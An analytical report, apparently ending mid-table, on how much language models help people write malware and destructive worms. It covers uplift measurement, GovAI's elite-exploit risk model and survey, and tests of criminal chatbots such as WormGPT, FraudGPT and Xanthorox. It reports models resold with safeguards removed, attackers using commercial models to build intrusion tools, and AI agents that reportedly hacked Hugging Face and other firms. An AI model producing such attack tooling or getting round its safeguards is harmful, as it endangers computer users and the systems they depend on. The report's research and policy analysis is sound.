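# Evidence on how much language models help people write malware and computer worms

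## What help with malware means and how it can be measured

Language models are AI systems that produce text, including computer code, in response to written requests. Programmers quickly adopted them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, as did some people who write malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take control of computers without permission. Few security researchers doubt that malware writers use these models, but they disagree about the effect. Models might increase the number of attackers by letting people write malware who couldn't before, or they might mainly save time for people who already knew how.

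Published assessments disagree about how much language models help attackers, especially unskilled ones. *LLMs & Ransomware*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, concludes that models speed up ransomware crews (criminals who lock a victim's data and demand payment) without transforming what they do. It also lists falling barriers to entry as a trend that models are accelerating. The security company Sophos says that every malicious use of AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that models were helping mostly people who already had skills, while beginners got little from them that ready-made scripts did not already provide. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the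 result of people using the same words for different things.

A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to another without its author directing each step. Some worms need a victim to open an attachment, though others spread without anyone doing anything. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take different skills. Help with malware can therefore mean help with an easy task or with a very hard one, such as writing what GovAI calls an elite exploit.

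Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person achieves, compared with the same person using other available resources. It can take the form of entry, which lets someone build what they could not have built before, or acceleration, which lets someone do what they already could, but faster or in greater quantity. Entry can apply to experienced programmers as well as beginners. For example, it includes a web developer with ten years' experience who, with a model's help, writes code for the core of an operating system for the first time. If the same developer uses a model to write a simple script, that is acceleration.

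Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that several organisations use it in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute means help with harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another. A company using the last definition could truthfully report "little uplift" for a model that helps people a great deal.

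### Which use of AI is at issue

News reports about "AI malware" conflate three things. The first is malware that a person writes with a model's help and then uses like any other malware. The second is malware that calls or carries a model while it runs. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28, sent requests to an online model and received new commands for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that runs a model on the machines it infects. The third is an AI system that attacks on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on AI agents that hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and three other firms.

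The distinction between entry and acceleration applies only when a person writes malware with a model's help. Malware that queries a model while it runs may have been written entirely by hand by an expert. When an agent attacks by itself, there is no human author whose abilities could be compared before and after using a model.

Statistics that mix these cases are misleading. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, which proposes a similar classification, gives the example of a 300 per cent rise in "AI-related incidents", which is meaningless if the count combines phishing emails written by a model with coding agents that accidentally installed a tampered component. Announcements of the "first-ever" AI malware need similar care, since many of them concern narrow research demonstrations, according to Recorded Future's *AI Malware*. A single attack can also fall into more than one category.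 Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to write tools for use against Mexican government bodies and to carry out parts of the intrusion, but only the tool-writing is evidence about authorship.

### Why uplift needs a comparison

Marek, a hypothetical person, can edit a script but has never written a program longer than a page. He wants malware that steals saved passwords, so he asks a chatbot for help, and by the end of the weekend he has a working version.

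How much the model helped Marek depends on what he would have used without it. With a search engine, tutorials and a lot of patience, he might have got the same result in two months. He could also have bought a finished kit on a forum for $100, or copied someone else's published source code and changed a few lines. Compared with having no help at all, the model gave him entry, because it let him do something he couldn't have done alone. Compared with the search engine, it gave him acceleration, cutting two months to a weekend. It may have given him no advantage over the kit, and he may even have been worse off with the model if the kit would have worked on the first evening and had fewer bugs.

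The right comparison depends on what people like Marek actually do. Hughes and colleagues report that most cybercrime already relies on pre-made code, templates and rented services, so for a beginner who only wants the result, the realistic alternative is often a ready-made kit. A kit is a less suitable comparison when nobody sells what the person wants. Halstead and Righetti apply the same test to overall risk by counting only "net new" risk, which is what AI adds to the technologies each attacker already has available.

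Experimenters face the same choice when they decide what the comparison group may use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run such studies and found that practice varies widely. Some studies allow the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. Two sound studies of the same model can therefore measure different amounts of uplift. The baseline also changes over time as ordinary tools incorporate AI and freely downloadable models improve. If researchers compare each new model only with last year's, each increase in uplift may look small even as the total grows large, which one of the specialists called a "boiling frog" problem.

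Some researchers express uplift as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

A value of 1 means no difference, and a value of 5 means a fivefold gain. The ratio works well for measuring acceleration but poorly for entry, because in a clear case of entry the person achieves nothing without the model, which makes the denominator zero and the ratio undefined. The ratio is also unstable when the success rate without the model is close to zero. If 5 of 50 people succeed with a model and 1 of 50 succeeds without one, U is 5, but one more chance success in the comparison group would have reduced it to 2.5.

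### How entry and acceleration change the risk

Risk modellers break expected harm into factors that they can estimate one at a time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, use four:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

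Entry raises the number of attackers. Acceleration mostly raises the number of attempts, though attackers can also spend the time they save on better preparation, which raises their chance of success. The table shows how each route would double the harm from a hypothetical population of 100 attackers.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
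|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before models | 100 | 2 | 10% | $50,000 | 20 | $1 million |
| Acceleration | 100 | 4 | 10% | $50,000 | 40 | $2 million |
| Entry: the original attackers | 100 | 2 | 10% | $50,000 | 20 | $1 million |
| Entry: newcomers | 400 | 1 | 5% | $50,000 | 20 | $1 million |

With entry there are five times as many attackers, most of them clumsy, while with acceleration the same hundred people are twice as busy. Both result in 40 successful attacks and $2 million in losses, so nobody could distinguish them by the number of victims or the total damage. To do that, we would need to know who the attackers are and what they could do before.

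Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and forecasters, who thought that safeguards (a developer's refusals, monitoring and account bans) would mainly hold back less skilled people, and that sophisticated attackers could probably get around them. If they are right, safeguards would do more against the 400 newcomers than against the busy hundred.

Murray and colleagues applied their four factors to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. All four factors contributed to the increase, and the AI systems gave no consistent advantage to either low-level or high-level attackers. These findings are weak evidence because they rest on judgements about how scores on security tests would translate into real attacks. Some of those judgements came from human experts and many from language models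 playing experts, and the team advises against relying on the exact numbers.

Simple multiplication works for frequent attacks of moderate size. Destructive worms are rare and can be enormous, and for them Halstead and Righetti ask how likely it is that at least one attack happens in a year. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the leading states. For each class *i* they multiply its capability by its willingness to get a probability p<sub>i</sub>, and then combine the classes:

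P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

Each term (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that a class does not attack. The product of these terms is the chance that no class attacks, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. Multiplying that last probability by the damage of an attack gives the expected harm.

The same arithmetic, applied to individuals, shows why entry matters so much for worms. Suppose ten people can release a worm, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so this year. The chance of at least one worm is then about 10 per cent. Doubling each person's chance raises it to about 18 per cent. Increasing the number of people from ten to a hundred, at the original 1 per cent each, raises it to 63 per cent. Halstead and Righetti's model includes the number of people in each class in its willingness term, though they write that a separate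 term might have been preferable.

### Five kinds of evidence

To tell whether a model enabled someone to write malware they couldn't have written before or helped them write it faster, an investigator needs to know what the person could already do, what the model contributed, and what would probably have happened without it. Public evidence seldom covers all three.

Sellers' claims are the easiest material to find. Criminals advertise chatbots that will supposedly write any malware on request. These advertisements show that the sellers expect buyers, but they are poor evidence that the chatbots work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that earlier services of this kind largely failed to work as promised. Hughes and colleagues warn that security vendors' reports are also far from objective, because a vendor gains by presenting a few small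 experiments as a major phenomenon.

Analysts also look for stylistic traces in the malware itself, because models have habits in how they structure code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 per cent accuracy in identifying which of twenty models wrote a program. However, it used a purpose-built set of 50,000 working programs and leaves malware attribution to future research. Real malware may mix a model's code with a person's edits and code copied from elsewhere. Even a certain match would show only that a model produced the code, not how skilled the user was, since a novice and an expert can ask for the same function and get the same answer.

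Malware authors sometimes expose their working files by mistake, which can include plans, instructions to the model and dated drafts. These files are the best evidence of how someone worked. Check Point Research's analysts first thought that VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework, was made by a team. They learned only from files the developer had left exposed that one person had built it with a coding agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can write, run and correct code over many steps. But investigators get these files from careless people and miss the careful ones, who may be more capable. A handful of leaks is also weak evidence of how common the practice is.

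AI companies have logs of their users' accounts, which can show exactly what a person asked for and sometimes that the person did not understand the reply. But a company usually cannot see what the user did with a rival's model or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision, and it may never learn whether the malware worked. Companies also choose which cases to publish and, as Hughes and colleagues observe, generally keep the underlying data to themselves. SentinelLABS calls outsiders' understanding of how attackers use models "severely limited" because most of what they know comes from the model providers' periodic reports, and it is easy to read too much into a few striking cases.

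Of the five methods, only randomised trials have a built-in comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task, and measure the difference. Completion rates help measure entry, which means doing something one couldn't do alone, and working times help measure acceleration, which means doing it faster. But a time limit can make acceleration look like entry. Someone who needs twelve hours alone and six with a model will fail an eight-hour test without the model and pass with it, even though the model only made them faster.

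Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described further difficulties. Researchers cannot recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. They have to narrow the task to make it manageable, and finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on another. People in the comparison group can cheat by opening a chatbot, which usually makes the model's effect look smaller than it is. The provider may change the model during the study without telling anyone. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one particular combination of people, task and model. Participants' skill with AI also changes. One of the specialists interviewed said that someone new to these tools might benefit little today but succeed at the same task after six months of practice.

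## What has kept most people from building destructive worms

In the early 2000s, one person could write a worm that reached millions of computers. Lone authors have released nothing comparable since about 2005. The reasons matter for judging language models, because a model can only let newcomers build destructive worms if it supplies what they lack. The GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti examines those reasons in detail. It covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, but not worms built for spying or sending spam.

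### From lone authors to states

Halstead and Righetti start from a list of the most damaging cyberattacks since 1998, which the researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled from public sources. Seventeen of the 21 attacks were worms, and 13 of those appeared between 1999 and 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute three of the 13 (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser) to lone hackers and, less confidently, five more. A group of Indian hackers released one, and it is still unknown who wrote the other four.

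Some of these worms took little work. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to develop and Sasser two person-months. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers and sent victims' passwords to its author, who apparently released it to prove his skill. Money clearly motivated only about a quarter of the 17 worms, and the creators of several others seem to have wanted to cause disruption or show what they could do. However, only two of the 13 early worms damaged data. The rest mostly clogged networks, disabled security software or sent spam, so the period is better evidence that people will release disruptive worms than that they will release destructive ones.

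Worms then became harder to write, partly because earlier worms had prompted better defences. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and a regular schedule of security fixes. In 2004 it turned on updates by default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 to 90 per cent. Criminal groups produced the next two worms on the list, Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. Conficker infected about 10 million machines and attracted so much attention that its Ukrainian makers never used it for a major attack. The next worms on the list date from 2017, when two states released one each.

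The list may exaggerate this decline. An attack qualifies only if a public source claimed that it did more than $800 million of damage, so more early worms would have qualified if claims were more inflated in the early years. Many of the very large claims from before 2005 came from a single security firm, mi2g, which critics accused of inflating its figures. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think the bias changed over time, which seems hard to reconcile with their own account of mi2g. Their other evidence is stronger. Independent counts show that many early worms did infect huge numbers of machines, and Calleja and colleagues found that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

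### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017 a leak gave everyone access to a kind of exploit that only a few states had been able to make. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the exploit, called EternalBlue, by 2012 and used it for espionage for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, along with other NSA tools. Microsoft released a fix for the underlying flaws on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April.

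North Korea's WannaCry appeared on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded payment, until a security researcher found a way to switch it off about seven hours into the attack. Russia's NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, where about three-quarters of its roughly 670,000 infections occurred. It also spread through the networks of foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping firm Maersk.

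Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused between $3 billion and $10 billion of damage and WannaCry between $1 billion and $4 billion. The NotPetya figure is better supported because it draws on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion of direct losses at eight companies and about $7.3 billion more among those companies' customers. No comparable study exists for WannaCry, so Halstead and Righetti reached their upper estimate by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, and their lower one by scaling up from losses in English hospitals.

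Both worms could have done much more harm, but WannaCry contained an off switch, NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to one country, and many potential victims had already installed Microsoft's fix. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion of damage in 2017, though they expect today's defences to make that harder.

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak of powerful exploits as a natural experiment. Nobody had released a major destructive worm for years before the leak, and two appeared within eleven weeks after it. Work on both worms had begun before the leak, which also fits the view that the attackers had lacked exploits. Russian hackers were working on NotPetya by December 2016, and in February 2017 researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not yet spread by itself. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to make such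 exploits, or unwilling to use them up on a worm when they could spy with them for years. Halstead and Righetti cannot tell which, but either way the exploits were scarce even for states.

The same events also suggest that building a destructive worm took more than the exploit. Anyone could get the tools for free, yet no hobbyist or criminal gang is known to have released anything as destructive as WannaCry. One unidentified developer released a worm called EternalRocks in May 2017, using seven of the leaked tools. It had no destructive component, and the developer shut it down within weeks, after press coverage. Even North Korea's state hackers made numerous errors in WannaCry. Lone developers might have succeeded with more time, but the exploits became much less useful within a few months as people installed the fix. Still, a free exploit was apparently not enough, in the time available,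 for the people whom a language model might newly enable.

### The elite-exploit bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti define an elite exploit as one that lets an attacker run code on a machine remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, requires no action by the victim, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. They argue that creating one is harder than all the other work of building a destructive worm combined.

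Halstead and Righetti's evidence on effort is suggestive but thin. According to press reports, NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Assuming a team of one to five people, Halstead and Righetti estimate that the exploit cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million. By contrast, software that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. Most of the remaining work is skilled labour, which they find hard to measure. WannaCry took between three person-months and two person-years, depending on the assumed team size and duration, so the difference in effort between making the exploit and making the rest of the worm could be large or fairly small.

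Prices suggest more clearly that few people can regularly write elite exploits. Brokers who supply governments offer $1 million to $7 million for one. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million and of individual professionals at 10,000 to 100,000. If people in either group could regularly write elite exploits, many would presumably sell them, and the price would fall sharply. Google also ran a six-month contest in 2016 with a $200,000 first prize for breaking into Android phones to roughly this standard, and it received no viable entries.

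Public records of attacks support this. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to sort 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited, from a database kept by Google's Project Zero team. It identified about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025, which attackers working for states or commercial spyware companies had used. Halstead and Righetti call this analysis preliminary, and it misses exploits that nobody has caught in use. A team led by Orange Tsai, a well-known independent researcher, discovered the flaws behind one of the nine, so exceptional people outside governments can evidently do some of this work, even if ordinary criminals cannot.

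Attackers may also be able to avoid the bottleneck, and Halstead and Righetti list three possibilities that their reviewers raised:

- **Many weaker exploits.** A worm could combine exploits for less popular or less well-defended software. Each would be easier to find, but the author would need more of them and would have to make them work together.
- **Worms that need some action by the user.** Most of the early worms relied on people opening attachments. Email filters now stop much of that, but a worm that infects visitors to popular websites might still travel far.
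- **Worms that change after release.** A worm that rewrote itself could be harder to stop. Researchers have built an AI-powered prototype that can learn as it goes, though only, as Scientific American reports, in an isolated virtual environment.

Halstead and Righetti leave all three for other studies and warn that AI might make one of them feasible before it makes elite exploits easy. Their damage estimates give a reason to take worms that rely on user action seriously, because the upper limit, about $150 billion, comes from scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's in which the worm enters each company through an email that an employee has to open. Worms that spread with stolen credentials would not need an elite exploit either. The bottleneck therefore explains well why worms like WannaCry are rare, but it is a weaker guide to the full range of worms that AI might help someone write.

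### What the survey respondents thought

To estimate how much the bottleneck matters, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments). They invited 33 people and gave them a 16-page version of the report without its probability estimates. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters answered again, but only four experts did.

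The experts were people the authors could easily reach, and some had already commented on drafts. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers with each other. The results therefore record what a few informed people thought, and one changed answer could noticeably move an expert median.

Each cell in the table below gives the authors' figure, then the later round's median for the experts, then its median for the superforecasters. "Willing" means the chance that at least one member of the class would release a destructive worm within a year if able to. The last two columns give the chance that a member of the class could do the work with a year's effort.

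| Class of attacker | Willing | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest, given an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
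| Leading state | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

Everyone agreed that the people most willing to release such a worm are the least able to. They disagreed sharply about the groups in the middle of the table. Halstead and Righetti gave experienced teams a 4 per cent chance of being willing to release one, because criminal groups have never knowingly released a worm to cause widespread destruction and have good reason to avoid the police attention it would bring. The median superforecaster said 90 per cent. Experts also disagreed about whether states like North Korea could write an elite exploit, with some putting the chance at 1 to 5 per cent and others above 50 per cent.

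The table also shows that the exploit is not the only obstacle for people working alone. Even with one in hand, an individual professional had at most an 8 per cent chance of finishing the worm. To show how much this matters, the calculation below uses the authors' medians. It multiplies the three figures for individual professionals to get their yearly chance of an attack, then combines the classes with the formula for "at least one attack". Suppose a model made elite exploits available to individual professionals and left every other class unchanged. In the last row, the model also raises individual professionals' chance of doing the rest to 50 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

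| Individual professionals | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest | Yearly chance of an attack by them | Yearly chance of an attack by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.1% | 8% | under 0.01% | 4% |
| Model helps with the exploit only | 100% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Model helps with both | 100% | 50% | 43% | 45% |

Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over ranges of values instead of multiplying medians, so these are not their results. But the calculation shows why it matters whether a model helps with every step. They think a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other steps too, since both depend on general coding ability. If so, it would enable people who previously could do neither to build destructive worms.

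### What uplift would cost

The survey's main questions asked respondents to imagine a scenario called "Elite Exploit Uplift", in which a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI models (the most capable available) enabled 25 per cent of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. Developing an exploit included finding the flaw. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. The survey estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 of these individual professionals, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

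If that happened, Halstead and Righetti conclude from their risk model, destructive worms would plausibly cause roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in extra damage a year. This counts only the first major worm, because a first attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators. The estimates are very uncertain, and within each group of them the top of the 90 per cent range is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

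In the first round, respondents also estimated the risk directly, without going through the model:

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
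| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled in both groups. The expected damage figures are less credible, because even the starting values look too high. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only destructive worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion of damage. Their damage averages around $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the median expert expected without any further AI progress. Halstead and Righetti call the starting values implausible and put more weight on their other estimates.

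All the uplift figures estimate what would happen if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits. They are not evidence that any of these hackers can. An expert could put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 41 per cent under that condition and still think the condition was many years away. Quoting the 41 per cent as a forecast for 2026 would leave out the condition.

The risk model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from the same AI, although they could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti expect the release of a more capable model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months, because AI can speed up writing fixes more easily than it can get people to install them. They are unsure which side would benefit more after that. Software companies could check new products with AI before selling them, so defenders might start to gain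 after six to twelve months.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

Respondents compared two policies with open-weight release without safeguards. Under the first, companies would keep their models on their own servers, train them to refuse requests for exploits and block ways around those refusals. The median respondent in both groups thought this would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some worried that sophisticated attackers would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits. The safeguards might then fail to hold back even unskilled attackers, who could buy those exploits.

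The alternative was to give defenders a head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers would get the unrestricted model four months before the company released it to everyone as an open-weight model. The median respondents expected this to reduce the risk as well. But many doubted that four months would be long enough to find and fix so many flaws, and some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti found no consensus on which policy would work best.

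### When the condition might be met

According to the report's summary, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 (the main text gives each date as a year later). Halstead and Righetti now say these forecasts look conservative. At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. That changed in 2026, most clearly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

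Even so, Halstead and Righetti did not think the condition had been met when they finished the report in mid-2026, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. The condition also concerns what moderately skilled people can achieve in three months, whereas the powerful exploits Anthropic had reported came from expert teams with very large computing budgets.

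## WormGPT and other chatbots sold to criminals as unrestricted

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots that, if they worked as advertised, would let a beginner create malware without knowing how to program or having to bypass a mainstream developer's safeguards. Researchers who tried to buy these products sometimes paid and got nothing. Among the chatbots they could use and whose workings they could identify, most were ordinary models resold under more threatening names. The chatbots could write malicious code, but mostly short, simple programs.

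### The original WormGPT

A programmer who called himself "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy market in hacking tools. He began selling it in June. He promised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". Access usually cost €60 to €100 a month, according to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, a report from the security company Cato Networks. A private installation cost about €5,000.

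Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the reporter Brian Krebs, identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer with a recent degree in information technology. Morais had already spent months selling malware that stole data and recorded keystrokes, and he had also sold a modified version of someone else's data-stealing program. He told Krebs that other programmers had done about two-thirds of the work on WormGPT and that roughly 200 customers had paid for it.

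Morais said WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download. He also claimed to have trained the model further on malware-related data, but conceded to Krebs that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI", apart from what he called its big dataset. In their study of underground forums, Hughes and colleagues found a similar admission from people who claimed to have built a much-publicised criminal chatbot, unnamed in the study, that also used GPT-J. When these people closed the chatbot, they wrote that users could get equal or better results from ChatGPT.

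WormGPT became famous in July 2023, when the security company SlashNext had it write an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the email "remarkably persuasive", but the test involved no malware.

Morais soon began to restrict the service. He told Krebs that he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored, not criminal. But he was still telling forum members that it would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. Krebs published Morais's name on 8 August 2023, and WormGPT's makers announced the same day that they were closing it, blaming media attention.

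WormGPT was a small business. *Malla*, a 2024 Indiana University study by Lin, Liao and colleagues, found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 payments to them, worth $28,325 in total. That is too few payments for 200 customers, though some may have paid in other ways. The last payment arrived on 12 September, five weeks after the announced closure. The researchers paid for WormGPT and never received access, and several forum users complained of the same thing. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a review that called WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and said it was just as restrictive as ChatGPT.

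"WormGPT" is a brand name and isn't evidence that the product ever wrote a worm. Krebs, Simonovich, and Lin and colleagues don't describe any worm made with it. Later sellers reused the name because people recognised it.

### FraudGPT and the other products of 2023

WormGPT soon had competitors. Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums and found 25 advertisements for 14 such services. The number of advertisements rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023. The sellers of FraudGPT, the best-known rival, promised phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials. The researchers paid for it but again got no access. Forum users called FraudGPT and two other services, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, scams.

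The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They identified the underlying model in seven cases, partly by comparing the chatbots' answers with those of known models. Six used models from OpenAI, and one used a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards. Three of the services stopped working in January 2024, when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on.

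Lin and colleagues tested the nine services with requests from the sellers' advertisements, making each request three times. About two-thirds of the best service's answers contained code that would compile, meaning it had no errors that would stop a computer from running it. The figure for the worst service was only 5 per cent. Price was no guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and produced code that compiled 22 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

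Code that compiles may still be harmless, so two security professionals examined 30 programs, 15 from these services and 15 from free chatbots on public websites. They judged 26 to be malicious, including some that deleted files and others that stole browser cookies.

The services did much worse at exploits. The researchers asked for programs to attack two publicly documented flaws in the same software. They received 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Sixteen of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Some of the services' exploits worked on training software with deliberate weaknesses, a much easier target. Attacking an already documented flaw is also far easier than creating an elite exploit.

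Lin and colleagues argue that the chatbots were a cheap way to get malware, because they cost between $5 and $199 while a worm called Charybdis sold for $399 on underground forums. The comparison is weak because it rests on one worm and sets the price of a finished product against the price of access to a tool. The tool's code often failed to compile, so a beginner who wanted a worm might well have done better to buy Charybdis.

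### New products under the WormGPT name

Sellers on BreachForums, another criminal forum, advertised one product as WormGPT in October 2024 and another in February 2025. Simonovich tested both products, which customers used through the messaging app Telegram. The seller of the October product had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members.

The February product was an interface to Grok, xAI's model. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that the October product ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. He based this on the product's hidden instructions, which mentioned Mixtral, and on technical details that matched Mixtral's design. He thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal material, but he offered no direct evidence. CyberScoop, reporting on his findings, noted that sellers more often assemble such products from open-source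 models and other tools.

Simonovich asked each product for a phishing email and for a script to collect passwords and other login details from a Windows computer. Both complied. He doesn't report running the scripts, so his test doesn't show whether they worked.

Another product, WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 2025. Its makers won't say which model it uses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked it for a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer. WormGPT 4 produced one, which Unit 42 describes as both functional and rudimentary, and also wrote a ransom note. Unit 42 then tested KawaiiGPT, a free chatbot whose maker claims to have built a custom model. KawaiiGPT wrote simple scripts for running commands on another computer and for stealing saved emails.

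Unit 42's own researchers decided what to ask for in these tests and judged the answers. No novices took part, so the tests do not directly support Unit 42's claim that WormGPT 4 lets "even novice attackers" launch operations that once required knowledgeable hackers. A script that encrypts files is also only one part of a ransomware attack. The attacker still has to get into the victim's network, which Unit 42 acknowledges when it writes that these tools leave the user free to concentrate on breaking in.

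### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's developer announced the chatbot in October 2024 and began advertising it openly on criminal forums in February 2025. He claimed that it ran custom-built models on its own servers and did not depend on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. A more advanced version, Agentex, would supposedly turn a description of ransomware into a finished program. He also insisted that Xanthorox was for security research, and he forbade customers to make phishing sites with it.

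Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the basic version of Xanthorox in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a report from the security company Trend Micro. They asked it for one program that would load and run hidden attack code and another that would disguise a website's code. Xanthorox wrote both with clear comments, and the researchers judged that the programs did what was asked.

These are the best results any tester reported from the later products, but the researchers who obtained them were experts. They specified in detail how the programs should work, using technical requirements that a beginner wouldn't know to ask for. The test is therefore good evidence that Xanthorox could save a skilled person time, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone who had never written malware.

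Sancho and colleagues also found that Xanthorox could not search the internet, although its interface had an option to do so, and that it had no information about fairly recent software flaws. Its developer seemed to have customised the model only to stop it from refusing requests and to give it a flirtatious personality. The researchers did not test Agentex and saw only a demonstration video.

When asked what model it used, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. Chatbots often get such questions wrong, but Google later confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that Xanthorox relied on several other commercial AI products. Google says it disabled all the accounts it had linked to Xanthorox.

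The table compares the products described so far, apart from the lesser-known ones in Lin and colleagues' study.

| Product | What its sellers offered | Underlying model | What testers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Help with any crime, from €60 a month | GPT-J | A persuasive phishing email; other researchers paid and got no access |
| FraudGPT (2023) | Phishing, malicious code and tutorials, €90 a month | Not established | Nothing, after paying |
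| WormGPT (October 2024) | An uncensored chatbot, by subscription or single payment | Mixtral | A phishing email and a script to steal passwords |
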